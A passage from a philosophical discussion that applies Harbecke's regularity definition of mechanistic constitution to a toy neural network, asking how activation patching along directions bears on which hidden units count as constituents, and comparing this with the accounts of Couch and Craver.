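Harbecke's definition needs no patching, but that may not protect it from this error. To apply it to the tiny network, suppose that the input is either 0 or 1, that a unit is active if its activity is above 0, and that the phenomenon is the network's recognition of a 1. Then in any ordinary run, either everything is inactive or h1, h3 and the output are active.

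The definition excludes the silent unit h2. Because h2 is never active, its activity accounts for no case of the phenomenon, and clause (ii) removes it from any list. The definition also excludes h2's inactivity, because a condition that always holds is redundant in every combination.

But the disconnected unit h1 meets the definition, because it is active exactly when the output is, as h2 was in the alarm. If directions count as possible parts, (1, 1, 0) meets it too, since h1 + h2 is positive in exactly the same runs. The activity along a direction (a, b, c) is (a + c)·x, so every direction follows the output unless a + c = 0. Ordinary runs therefore give even less reason than patching to single out h3, since patching at least shows that h1 does nothing alone.

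Suppose a regularity theorist adds runs in which someone switches off h1 or h3. These runs exclude h1 and leave "h3 is active" as the only minimal list. Now suppose someone also patches along (1, 1, 0), from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0. The hidden activity is (½, ½, 0) and the output is 1. The activity of h3 can't account for this output because h3 is inactive, and we know from the run with h3 switched off that h1 is not sufficient. The only minimal list is now "h2 or h3". If every run that takes place counts, a single patch is enough to make the silent unit h2 a constituent.

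This result doesn't explain how the network recognises a 1 in ordinary runs, though one could defend it because h2 did produce the output in the patched run and Harbecke's lists are meant to include alternative mechanisms. Couch's account handles the case better because it concerns what was needed on a particular occasion, and h2 was needed only in the patched run.

A regularity theorist could instead count an altered run only if every unit has a value that it also takes in some ordinary run. This rule requires no causal notion, and it allows researchers to switch off h1 or h3. It excludes the patch because h2 is never ½ in an ordinary run. Craver and colleagues require matched experiments to involve overlapping ranges of activity, which excludes h2 for a similar reason.

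Both rules depend on taking h1 and h2 as the parts. If the parts are s and d, then s is 1 and d is 0 in the patched run, and each takes that value in some ordinary run. The patch is then a legitimate test, and s passes it.
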